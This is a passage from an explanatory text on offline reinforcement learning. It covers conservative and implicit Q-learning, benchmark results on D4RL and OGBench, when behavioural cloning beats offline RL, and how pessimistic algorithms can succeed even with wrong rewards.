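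Here a is the recorded action, and the sum Σ runs over all possible actions a′. In the first term, the logarithm is close to the highest Q-value when one action's Q-value is well above the rest, so the term penalizes the critic whenever some action has a much higher Q-value than the recorded one. The number α sets the size of this penalty. The second term is the usual training error.

In the example, the estimates are 10 for stepping in place and 20 for lunging, so the penalty is almost exactly 10α. The critic can reduce the penalty by lowering the value of lunging, and no recorded lunge pulls that value back up. Once it falls well below 10, the penalty nearly vanishes and stepping in place has the highest value. The target then returns to about 10.

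Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is at most its true value. The α needed shrinks as the dataset grows. If α is too large, the critic undervalues good actions as well as bad ones, which keeps the policy closer to the data than it needs to be. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on the walker and HalfCheetah as the share of random data mixed with expert data grew.

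The guarantee applies to the return, so it protects against a fall only if falling reduces the reward. A later section covers when pessimism can still act as a safety constraint.

### Using only recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never evaluating an unrecorded action during training. Their method adds a second estimate, V(s), for the value of being in a state. It trains V(s) on the Q-values of recorded actions by minimising an expectile loss:

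E[|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²], where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The expression 1(u < 0) is 1 if the recorded action is worth less than V(s) and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. If τ is 0.9, actions worth more than V(s) count nine times as much as those worth less, which pulls V(s) towards the value of the best recorded action.

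The critic then learns from the target r + γV(s′), without searching over actions. In the example, V(s) equals the value of stepping in place, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the estimate of 20 for lunging is not used.

τ matters once the data contain more than one action. Suppose half of the recorded robots instead sat down, which ended the episode with a reward of 4. V(s) is then τ times the value of stepping in place plus (1 − τ) times 4. With τ at 0.5, the estimated value of stepping in place settles at about 5.1, because V(s) weights the two actions equally, as if the robot would sit down half of the time. The estimate is about 7.2 with τ at 0.9 and about 9.5 with τ at 0.99. It approaches the correct value of 10 as τ approaches 1.

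Kostrikov and colleagues estimate V(s) separately so that lucky outcomes don't inflate the value of risky actions. If a risky step usually makes the robot fall but once carried it forward, a high expectile over all outcomes would value the step as if that one success were typical. Their method uses the expectile to give more weight to good actions, while the critic averages over what happens after each one.

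The final step turns these values into a policy by weighted cloning. The policy copies the recorded actions, but each one counts in proportion to

exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

With β at 0, this is ordinary behavioural cloning. With β at 1 and τ at 0.9, stepping in place counts about 24 times as much as sitting down, so the policy chooses stepping about 96 percent of the time. The trained policy network can still produce an action not in the data, but no such action has influenced the value estimates.

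### Results on D4RL

Until about 2024, researchers mostly tested these methods on *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets for simulated tasks. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert, except in the maze tasks, where the score is the percentage of successful attempts. The results below are from Kumar and colleagues. SAC is another standard online algorithm, here trained on a fixed dataset, and "medium" data come from a partly trained policy.

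| Dataset | SAC | Behavioural cloning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |

Offline learning gained almost nothing over cloning on expert data and gained the most on mixed data. Kostrikov and colleagues report that implicit Q-learning did especially well on the mazes, which require the robot to combine parts of different recorded routes, as in the earlier example of two pilots' landings. They found that methods which estimate the value of the behaviour policy and improve that policy only once did poorly on the mazes, although they work well on simple locomotion.

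The comparisons between offline methods are less certain. Fujimoto and Gu added up the scores on 15 locomotion datasets and got 979 for TD3+BC, 764 for conservative Q-learning and 595 for cloning. But when they ran Kumar and colleagues' own code for conservative Q-learning, it scored lower than originally reported, for example 44 instead of 58 on the hopper's medium data. They also found that small implementation details strongly affected some methods. Researchers can tune such details by testing policies in the simulator, which an engineer with only a dataset cannot do.

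More varied data also helps. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, even algorithms designed for offline learning failed to beat that policy.

Fujimoto and Gu's most important finding for safety is that the performance of policies trained offline varied widely. They ran each final policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. Policies trained online varied little, but offline policies with good averages sometimes did very badly in single episodes. Offline performance also depended on exactly when training stopped. Every offline method they tested, including their own, had this problem. They suspect that distribution shift is the cause, and conclude that average scores are not enough to justify offline learning in safety-critical work.

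### Longer tasks on OGBench

Researchers now consider D4RL too easy to separate the best methods. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's standard tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses OGBench instead. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets, including ones for walking robots in mazes and for a robot arm that moves cubes or solves button puzzles. The benchmark is designed for agents that receive a goal instead of a reward, so to test ordinary offline reinforcement learning, researchers fix a goal and label the recorded steps with rewards for reaching it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes a standard set of ten environments with five of these fixed-goal tasks each.

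Many recent methods replace the simple policy of TD3+BC with a flow-based one. Suppose half of the recorded robots passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that outputs one action and minimises squared distance to the data would head straight into the obstacle. A flow-based policy starts with random noise and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action, so some noise samples can lead to the left and others to the right. During training, a network receives mixtures of noise x₀ and a recorded action a in varying proportions, and learns to predict the direction a − x₀.

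Training such a flow policy to maximise the Q-function as well is awkward, because the training signal has to pass back through all the small steps. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) avoids this by training the flow policy only to clone the data. A second policy, which produces an action in a single step, is trained to choose actions that have high Q-values and stay close to the flow policy's action for the same noise. This only keeps the second policy near the data, so the critic can still overestimate the value of actions that policy can reach. *Q-Flow* (2026), a later flow-based method, reports an average success rate 10.6 percentage points higher than Flow Q-Learning on the standard OGBench tasks, and 31 points higher in a giant maze.

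More data alone does not solve the longest tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested existing methods on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and many stopped improving well below the best possible performance. Its experiments point to task length as the main cause. This may be because errors accumulate through the Bellman equation. If each update adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, and γ is 0.99, the errors can add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

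Horizon reduction shortens the chain of updates. One way is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and the robot carries them out in order. With chunks of five, the critic adds up five recorded rewards before it needs another estimate. The same error of 0.1 per update then adds up to only about 2. In the paper's experiments, several techniques for shortening the horizon helped substantially, including its own method, SHARSA.

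Chunking also has drawbacks. A chunk of five actions has five times as many numbers as a single action, which makes the values harder to learn, and a robot that slips during a chunk can't change its plan until the chunk ends. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can remove the information needed to identify the best policy. *QPILOTS* (2026) uses chunks for robot arms but single actions for navigation.

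*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that offline methods with chunking have reached the limit of what they can learn from OGBench's default datasets, which contain 1 to 3 million steps. It therefore uses datasets of 100 million steps and harder tasks, with up to eight cubes and larger button puzzles. Q-Flow with chunking had the best average of the methods compared, but it still struggled with some smaller tasks, including one with two cubes and a four-by-four puzzle with sparse rewards. The Q-Flow paper suggests that chunking itself may make the values harder to estimate there. The largest mazes are also still hard because they take thousands of steps. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) notes that earlier methods have failed on them, and it combines chunking with a separate policy that plans the route.

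## Copying an expert or reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations

An engineer with good demonstrations may not need offline reinforcement learning. On D4RL's expert data, it performed barely better than behavioral cloning, which is simpler and needs no rewards. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked when offline learning does better than cloning on the same amount of data, including expert data. The paper's larger experiments use conservative Q-learning as the offline method, and Aviral Kumar had also led the work on that method.

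### How a clone's mistakes add up

As the drone example showed, one mistake can lead a clone into unfamiliar states, where further mistakes are likely. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the bound on the resulting losses grows with the square of the task's length.

A short calculation explains the square. Suppose a flight has H steps, the clone makes its first mistake at any given step with probability at most ε, and it never recovers from a mistake. A mistake at the first step spoils all H steps, a mistake at the second spoils H − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

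ε · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε · H(H + 1)/2

When ε is 0.001, the loss is about 20 for a flight of 200 steps and about 80 for a flight of 400, so doubling the length quadruples it.

With a sparse reward the loss grows more slowly. If a flight earns 1 for an intact landing and 0 otherwise, a mistake lowers the return by at most 1, whenever it happens. The loss then depends only on the chance of making any mistake, which is at most εH, or 0.2 for 200 steps and 0.4 for 400. Kumar and colleagues study tasks of this kind, in which no episode can return more than 1.

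Action chunking shortens the chain of updates for a critic. It can also reduce compounding errors in a cloned policy, because the policy makes fewer decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes cloned policies for delicate robot work that use action chunking for this reason.

### The coverage coefficient

To compare the two methods, Kumar and colleagues need a measure of how well a dataset covers what the best policy would do. For each state s and action a, let d*(s, a) be the share of its time that the optimal policy spends taking a in s, with later steps counting for less because of discounting. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset that consists of the same state and action. The coverage coefficient C* is the smallest number for which

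d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C*

holds for every state and action. If the optimal policy spends 1 percent of its time on the final touchdown, but touchdowns make up only 0.2 percent of the records, C* is at least 5. If the dataset contains no touchdowns, no finite C* exists. The worst-covered part of the task determines the coefficient, however good the rest of the data may be.

C* is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the data match the optimal policy's behaviour exactly. It is rarely 1 for real demonstrations, because people make mistakes. C* can exceed 1 even if the expert is faultless, because a robot that starts from different positions than the expert did spends its time in different states.

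### What the bounds allow

Kumar and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far each method's policy can fall short of the optimal return, on average over possible datasets. Leaving out logarithms and constant factors, the bounds are

cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

offline learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

Here |S| is the number of states and N is the number of recorded steps. H is the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor γ of 0.99 gives an H of 100. The offline bound applies to a pessimistic algorithm that subtracts a penalty from each action's reward, and the penalty is larger for actions with few records.

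The first term of the cloning bound is the demonstrator's shortfall, which a clone reproduces however much data it has. The second term comes from states that the dataset misses and shrinks as the dataset grows. Both terms of the offline bound shrink with more data. The following values are for a task with |S| = H = 100.

| C* | Recorded steps | Bound for cloning | Bound for offline learning |
|---|---|---|---|
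| 1 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 10 million | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1.01 | 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 1.01 | 10 million | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With perfect data, cloning has the better bound. When C* rises by only 0.01, the order reverses, and a hundred times more data barely helps the clone. (Kumar and colleagues write that cloning can keep a permanent error only where C* = 1. This appears to be a slip, since the permanent term in their bound is zero there and positive for any C* above 1.)

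Comparing upper bounds does not prove that offline learning is better. A cloned policy with a bound of 0.5 on its shortfall might fall short by only 0.01, for example if the demonstrator's mistakes were harmless. The bounds give each method's worst-case guarantee, and even those values are rough because constants are missing.

### Why perfect demonstrations leave a tie

For C* = 1, Kumar and colleagues also prove that any method that learns from a fixed dataset has an expected shortfall of at least about |S|H/N on some task. Cloning already achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors, so offline reinforcement learning cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions.

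If a perfect expert always takes the same action in a given state, the records contain no other action to compare it with, so the rewards cannot help the algorithm choose. Neither method has data on states the expert never visited, so any choice there is a guess. A neural network may still choose well by generalising from similar states, but the proof does not assume this.

Offline reinforcement learning can do better than copying the expert if most decisions do not matter much. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many actions there are nearly as good as the best one. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes to the door, but it has to steer precisely through the doorway, which is a critical state. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways, but an imprecise grasp may drop or break it.

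In the wide room, an offline algorithm can use the rewards to learn which directions are good enough. A clone trained without rewards gives equal weight to every recorded direction, including the occasional bad one. In the doorway, the two methods do equally well. Kumar and colleagues prove that an offline algorithm can beat cloning on nearly perfect data when a typical episode contains about one critical state. However, their proof covers only one algorithm and assumes that every action appears in every state at least a minimum number of times. Demonstrations by a careful expert would not normally satisfy this assumption, because the expert avoids bad actions.

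Their counterexample is a walk along a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal. Every state there is critical, so this argument gives no reason to prefer offline reinforcement learning to copying the expert. The same is largely true for a drone flying close to obstacles.

### Learning from failures and joining recordings

Offline reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the data include mistakes. An offline algorithm trained on a record of a drone that drifted off course and crashed can learn to avoid drifting, provided that the crash lowered the return, whereas a cloned policy would copy the drift. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked whether offline reinforcement learning from a noisy expert could beat cloning a good one.

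Their theoretical answer is less convincing than their experiments. They assume that every state and action that matters to the optimal policy makes up at least a share b of the dataset. They then derive a bound for offline learning that grows with √H, compared with H for cloning. But they get this bound by setting b to about √H/N. This cancels N, the number of recorded steps, so the bound no longer shrinks with more data. When returns lie between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1, yet √H is 10 when H is 100.

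A mixed dataset also allows stitching, or joining parts of different recordings, as in the earlier example of the two pilots. Even a failed recording can be useful. Suppose one recording runs from the entrance of a maze to a junction and then into a dead end. Another starts in a side corridor, passes through the same junction and reaches the goal. The Bellman equation passes value back from the goal to the junction, and from there to the entrance along the failed recording. The learned policy can then follow the failed recording to the junction and the successful one to the goal.

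A cloned policy would turn the wrong way at the junction about half the time. Filtered cloning, which copies only the recordings with the highest returns, would discard the one recording that starts at the entrance.

The same maze helps to explain why methods that improve the behaviour policy only once did poorly on D4RL's mazes. Suppose the entrance also has a door to a small prize worth 0.7, while the goal is worth 1. The recorded robots turned the wrong way at the junction half of the time, so going to the junction has an estimated value of 0.5, ignoring discounting. After one round of improvement, the policy turns correctly at the junction, but it chooses the prize at the entrance because 0.7 is more than 0.5. In the second round, the junction's estimated value rises to 1 because the policy now turns correctly there, so the robot learns to go to the junction instead. Long tasks with many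 junctions may need many rounds.

### Mazes, robot arms and Atari games

Kumar and colleagues began with small grids in which the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing after stepping into lava. One move in ten went in the wrong direction. Cloning did best with perfect data, as the theory predicts. Offline reinforcement learning did much better than cloning when the recordings started from different squares than the tests, even though the expert acted optimally in every square. Its advantage grew as they replaced more of the expert data with random data.

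They then turned to larger simulated tasks with a reward only for success:

- **Mazes.** A four-legged robot had to reach a fixed goal. A scripted policy recorded 500,000 steps, either from the starting point used in the tests or from random places in the maze.
- **Arm.** A robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, using camera images. In the harder versions, it first had to close another drawer or move an object out of the way. The expert dataset for each version had 5,000 successful attempts by a script. A noisy version of the script recorded another 5,000 attempts, many of which failed.
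- **Hand.** A hand with 24 joints had to hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball. People provided the demonstrations.

The table gives success rates in percent. A dash means that the paper has no result for that combination.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data, untuned | The same, tuned | Conservative Q-learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, same start | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
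| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Large maze, same start | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Large maze, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Arm, open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Arm, close a drawer first | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Arm, move an object first | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hand, hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Hand, door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
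| Hand, pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |

Both methods failed completely at moving the ball. The results are averages over three training runs, and several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

In the most impressive result, on the arm, a clone trained only on successful attempts completed the hardest version 14.5 percent of the time, while offline learning from a noisy script's data, which was full of failures, completed it 85.7 percent of the time. But the comparison does not include a clone trained on the noisy data. The noisy attempts covered more varied situations, and some recovered from errors, so a clone might also have benefited from them. The experiment shows that noisy data with rewards can be more useful than clean data without them, but it does not separate the effect of the rewards from that of the variety.

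The hand results are the least favourable to offline reinforcement learning. Even after tuning, it did only slightly better than cloning on two tasks and did worse on the door task, and all these differences were within the variation between runs. Kumar and colleagues describe these human demonstrations as narrow. When the data contain little variety, rewards provide little information about which actions are better.

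In seven Atari games, the recordings came from an agent that had learned online. The expert data were the last million steps of its training, and the noisy data combined half of those steps with an equal number from early in training. Tuned offline learning on the expert data beat cloning in five games and lost in Pong and Q*bert. Offline learning on the noisy data also beat the clone of the expert data in five games, sometimes by a wide margin (158 to 41 in Asterix). On the noisy data, it beat a method with a single round of improvement in five games, which fits the argument about stitching.

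Without tuning, conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning on most of the robot tasks. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without testing policies in the simulator, by watching the estimated Q-values during training. If the estimates kept falling, they concluded that the critic was overfitting and regularised it by randomly switching off 40 percent of the units in each layer. If the estimates settled, they used a different regulariser that lets the network fit more. They did use simulator tests for cloning, which gave it an advantage, because they reported its best result from any point in training. An engineer with only a dataset could tune conservative Q-learning the same way, but could not directly check that the tuning had worked.

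### The case for cloning

Other researchers have found cloning better. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six offline algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks, using human demonstrations of varying quality. Kumar and colleagues cite this study as one that favours cloning, either of the whole dataset or of its best recordings, and as evidence that offline reinforcement learning can perform poorly without careful tuning. Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, however, since Kumar and colleagues' own tuned algorithm gained little from human demonstrations of the hand tasks.

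A theoretical reply came from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They argue that compounding error is less of a problem than the classical analysis suggests. They study clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which is already standard in practice. For each recorded action a in state s, the clone pays

log(1/π(a | s))

so it pays nothing if it gave the recorded action a probability of 1, and more as that probability falls. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the set of policies that the clone can represent, Π, includes the expert's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's return falls short of the expert's by at most

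8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.14 whether each demonstration has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof considers whole episodes instead of single steps. The clone and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate that chance without any distribution shift. Each episode with a disagreement loses at most R in reward.

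This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They start from an error rate per step, and in the worst case the errors are spread so that most long episodes contain at least one, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the chance that an episode contains any error. Foster and colleagues' result also agrees with Kumar and colleagues' bounds for perfect data. If n demonstrations have about H steps each, the dataset has N = nH steps, and the term |S|H/N becomes |S|/n, which does not depend on episode length either.

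Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning agents trained by reinforcement learning. The gap between clone and expert did not grow with the length of the task for a simulated walker, and it shrank slightly in the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. Each clone had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert's policy.

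There is no such assurance with a human expert, because a pilot may react to the sound of the motors, which the clone cannot hear. If even the best available clone disagrees with the expert on a small share of steps, that share can again be multiplied by the length of the task. The guarantee is also weaker for experts who vary their actions at random. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of the task's length, even for methods that consult the expert during training.

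Foster and colleagues also measure the clone against its demonstrator, not against a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning. Their analysis gives an engineer with excellent demonstrations less reason to worry about long tasks, but it doesn't show how to outperform a mediocre demonstrator.

Better policy networks have also narrowed the gap between cloning and offline reinforcement learning in practice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that cloning can perform comparably to many popular offline methods if the policy can represent several distinct ways of acting. One such policy uses a diffusion model, which works much like the flow-based policies described earlier. On the hopper's medium data, the diffusion clone scored 65.3, compared with 52.9 for an ordinary clone and 59.3 for TD3+BC. The consistency policy, a related clone that needs less computation,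 scored 71.7. But MOReL, an offline method that learns a model of the robot's dynamics, scored 95.4, so rewards can still help even when better cloning is available.

For noisy experts, *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) again reports that offline learning outperforms cloning.

### When to use each

Cloning is the better choice when the demonstrations are consistently good, the robot starts from the same range of positions as the demonstrator, and matching the demonstrator is enough. It also suits projects with no reliable reward labels or little opportunity to tune. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov that cloning compares more favourably when engineers can test only a few policies.

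Offline reinforcement learning is more promising than copying an expert when the recordings contain both successes and failures, and the rewards distinguish them. It could help most in long tasks with many acceptable routes and only a few critical moments, especially if different recordings contain different parts of a good solution. It also has an advantage when the starting positions change, provided that the data cover the new positions.

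If the data are too clean, Kumar and colleagues suggest training a clone, recording its attempts and adding them to the dataset for offline learning. This is practical for a robot arm that can drop things safely, but with a drone, some of the recorded attempts would be crashes. Kumar and colleagues also mention simulating detours from recorded states and labelling the failures, which would avoid real crashes if the simulator is accurate enough. Household robots in a later case also start from clones and improve through practice.

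Training a clone first makes sense in any case, because it is simple and gives the offline policy a baseline to beat. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if a sophisticated offline algorithm cannot beat the clone, the dataset may not contain enough information for reliable improvement, or the algorithm may be overfitting its value estimates.

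## Recorded data with the wrong rewards

Offline reinforcement learning is supposed to beat cloning because it uses rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with useless or misleading ones. The learned policies often still outperformed both a cloned policy and the policy that had produced the data. If this held in general, a designer who could not write a good reward could collect recordings instead.

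Their main example is D4RL's hopper, the one-legged robot. At each step it earns 1 for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small charge for effort. Li and colleagues replaced this reward in three ways:

- **Zero.** Every step earns 0.
- **Random.** Every step earns a random number between 0 and 1.
- **Negated.** Every step earns the true reward with its sign reversed. An online learner could then do well by hopping backwards or falling over at once.

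They trained policies with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm that sets its critic against its policy. The policy π tries to maximise

A = E[Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)]

where a is the recorded action. The critic minimises A + β · B, where B measures how badly its estimates violate the Bellman equation on the data. The critic therefore looks for values that fit the data but make the policy look worse than the recorded behaviour. It has the most freedom to do this for unrecorded actions, and a smaller β makes it more pessimistic.

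The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC, with a clone for comparison. "Medium-replay" data come from many different policies.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
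| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert mixed | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the robot fell. This deletion explains much of the negated reward's large apparent advantage over the true reward on the hopper's random data. When they made the same deletion but kept the true reward, the score rose from 5.6 to 18.8. The policy trained on negated rewards stayed upright for an average of 959 of 1,000 steps, compared with 22 for the recorded robots. But it earned only about a quarter as much per step as an expert, probably because it mostly stood still.

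The medium data give a cleaner result. With zero rewards, the hopper almost never fell and scored slightly higher than with the true reward, even after the same deletion. The true reward also increases with speed, which may lead a policy to take riskier hops.

### Why a short recording looks bad

Suppose episodes last up to ten steps and every recorded reward is zero. One recording stops at step 3 because the robot fell, and another runs to the end. A pessimistic algorithm has no data on what follows step 3, so it assigns a low reward, say −1, to each missing step. The short recording then scores −7 and the complete one scores 0. The algorithm learns to act as in the complete recording, even though the recorded rewards don't penalize falling.

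The value assumed for each missing step has to be low enough. Suppose negated rewards give −1 for every upright step, and the complete recording scores −10. If missing steps are also valued at −1, a recording with three steps and seven missing scores −3 − 7 = −10, the same as the complete one. Valuing each missing step at −2 lowers the short recording's score to −17. In the experiments, Li and colleagues let ATAC's value estimates fall to twice the worst possible return.

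They also show the effect in a small grid, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. In 400 of the 500 recordings, the agent runs into the lava and stops there. In the other 100, it takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out. A clone copies the most common route and ends up in the lava.

The offline method in this test was pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action. Online methods often do the opposite and raise uncertain estimates to encourage exploration, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Li and colleagues use a penalty of β/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain the action in that state, so quadrupling the records halves the penalty. They also give unrecorded actions the lowest possible value. The method found the best route with the true reward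 and with all three wrong ones. Because moves in this grid have predictable results, the low value for unrecorded actions was enough without the penalty.

The clone also takes only recorded actions here, but it chooses them one at a time, without estimating whether they lead to a point where the recordings stop.

### A constraint that nobody wrote

Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

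maximise E[return under the recorded rewards] subject to E[steps outside the data] = 0

This is a constrained Markov decision process like the one for the landing drone. The cost is 1 whenever the policy takes an action that never appears in the data for that state, and the cost limit is zero.

Many reward functions agree with the recorded labels on the data and differ elsewhere. The proof relies on a pessimistic algorithm finding a policy that does nearly as well as any well-covered alternative under all of these functions whose rewards do not fall below some minimum. One of them imposes a large penalty for every step outside the data, so the learned policy must do well under that penalty too. If episodes have H steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies differ by at most 2H. A penalty of 2H + 1, or 21 for ten steps, therefore outweighs anything a policy could gain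 by leaving the data.

Li and colleagues prove this for ATAC, MOReL and several other algorithms, assuming finite numbers of states and actions. Their proofs do not cover conservative Q-learning or implicit Q-learning.

Staying within the data helps only if the data lead to good behaviour. Li and colleagues call this condition positive data bias. The data are positively biased if, for every reward in a chosen set of possibly wrong ones, any policy that solves the constrained problem has a true return within a small amount ε of the best possible. A smaller ε means a stronger bias.

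Their main theorem combines the two ideas. Suppose the data cover everything the best policy would do, the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the bias is strong. Then for every reward in the set,

best true return − true return of the learned policy ≤ O(ι)

and the discounted probability that the policy has left the data is also at most O(ι). The number ι shrinks towards zero as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. With a weaker bias, ε is added to the first bound.

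Potential-based shaping meets the condition because shaped rewards rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, so the best policy within the data is the same under either. Data from an optimal policy also meet the condition, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting optimally, and even a negated reward then does no harm. In the table, the hopper's scores on expert data hardly change with the reward.

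An expert who makes occasional mistakes can break this condition. Suppose a pilot makes a wasteful but survivable turn once in a thousand steps. A clone will make the turn about as often, but an offline learner trained on negated rewards may make it at every opportunity, because it has the highest value among the recorded actions.

A third kind of positive bias arises when longer recordings contain better behaviour. This is common when people stop a robot that is about to fail. The bias can occur even if the recorded policies were poor, as with the hopper's random data.

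Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is "doubly robust", meaning it succeeds if either the rewards or the data are right. Shaping is an example of the first case, and purely expert data of the second.

### When the wrong rewards did harm

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. The wrong rewards did the most harm where survival time was a poor indicator of performance. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, but scores in its mixed dataset range from 0 to nearly 100. ATAC's score on that dataset fell from 91.5 with the true reward to 41.0 with the negated one, well below the clone's 67.9.

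Broader data also made the algorithms more sensitive to reward errors. The hopper's medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, some much better than others, and ATAC needed the true reward to identify the better ones. With negated rewards, its score fell by more than half, though it still beat the clone. Wider coverage helps an algorithm find a better policy when the reward is right, but it also gives the algorithm more bad options to choose from when the reward is wrong. An engineer who distrusts the reward may do better with a narrow set of good recordings.

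The other four algorithms gave mixed results:

- **PSPI**, whose critic looks for the lowest values that roughly fit the data, behaved much like ATAC.
- **Implicit Q-learning** kept most of its performance on some datasets and lost it on others. On the hopper's medium data it scored 57 with the true reward and between 53 and 63 with the wrong ones.
- **Conservative Q-learning** almost always failed on the walker. On the medium data its score fell from 81 to 2 with zero rewards. But it also scored 2 with the true reward once the falls were deleted, so the wrong labels were probably not the main cause. Li and colleagues suspect that its training became unstable without recorded endings.
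- **The decision transformer**, which predicts actions from past steps and a requested return, scored about the same with every reward on most datasets. It has no pessimism to adjust and does not explicitly maximise the return, so its results are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

The robot-arm tasks came from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, a script made 10 recordings and a noisy version of it made another 100. Li and colleagues then tested the policies on new goals. On the peg-insertion task, the clone succeeded 58 percent of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward and 83 to 92 percent with the wrong ones. On other tasks, ATAC did worse than the clone whichever reward it was given, and on the hand-insertion task its success rate fell from 80 percent to 36 percent when the rewards were all zero.

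The peg result is surprising because long failures had the highest recorded returns under the random and negated rewards. But Li and colleagues had marked each success as the end of the task, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, while failures simply stopped after 500 steps. The researchers note that without these marks, successes and failures would have the same length and the data would generally have no positive bias.

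The marks are another form of success label, and deleting the hopper's falls also requires a person or rule to recognise a fall. These experiments therefore support the earlier suggestion that a simple judgement of success or failure can be enough, but that judgement is still needed.

The true reward also influenced the results through tuning. For each dataset and wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of most algorithms and kept the setting that scored best under the true reward. Measuring that score again requires a simulator.

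### Datasets on which rewards matter

Shin, Dragan and Brown had independently noticed that offline algorithms could learn from zero or random rewards on D4RL. This is a problem for research on learning rewards from people's preferences, which often used D4RL for testing. If a policy can score well without reward information, a high score does not show that the algorithm has learned those preferences.

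Li and colleagues propose training on wrong rewards as a routine check. They estimate the bias of a dataset as

J* / (J* − J_worst)

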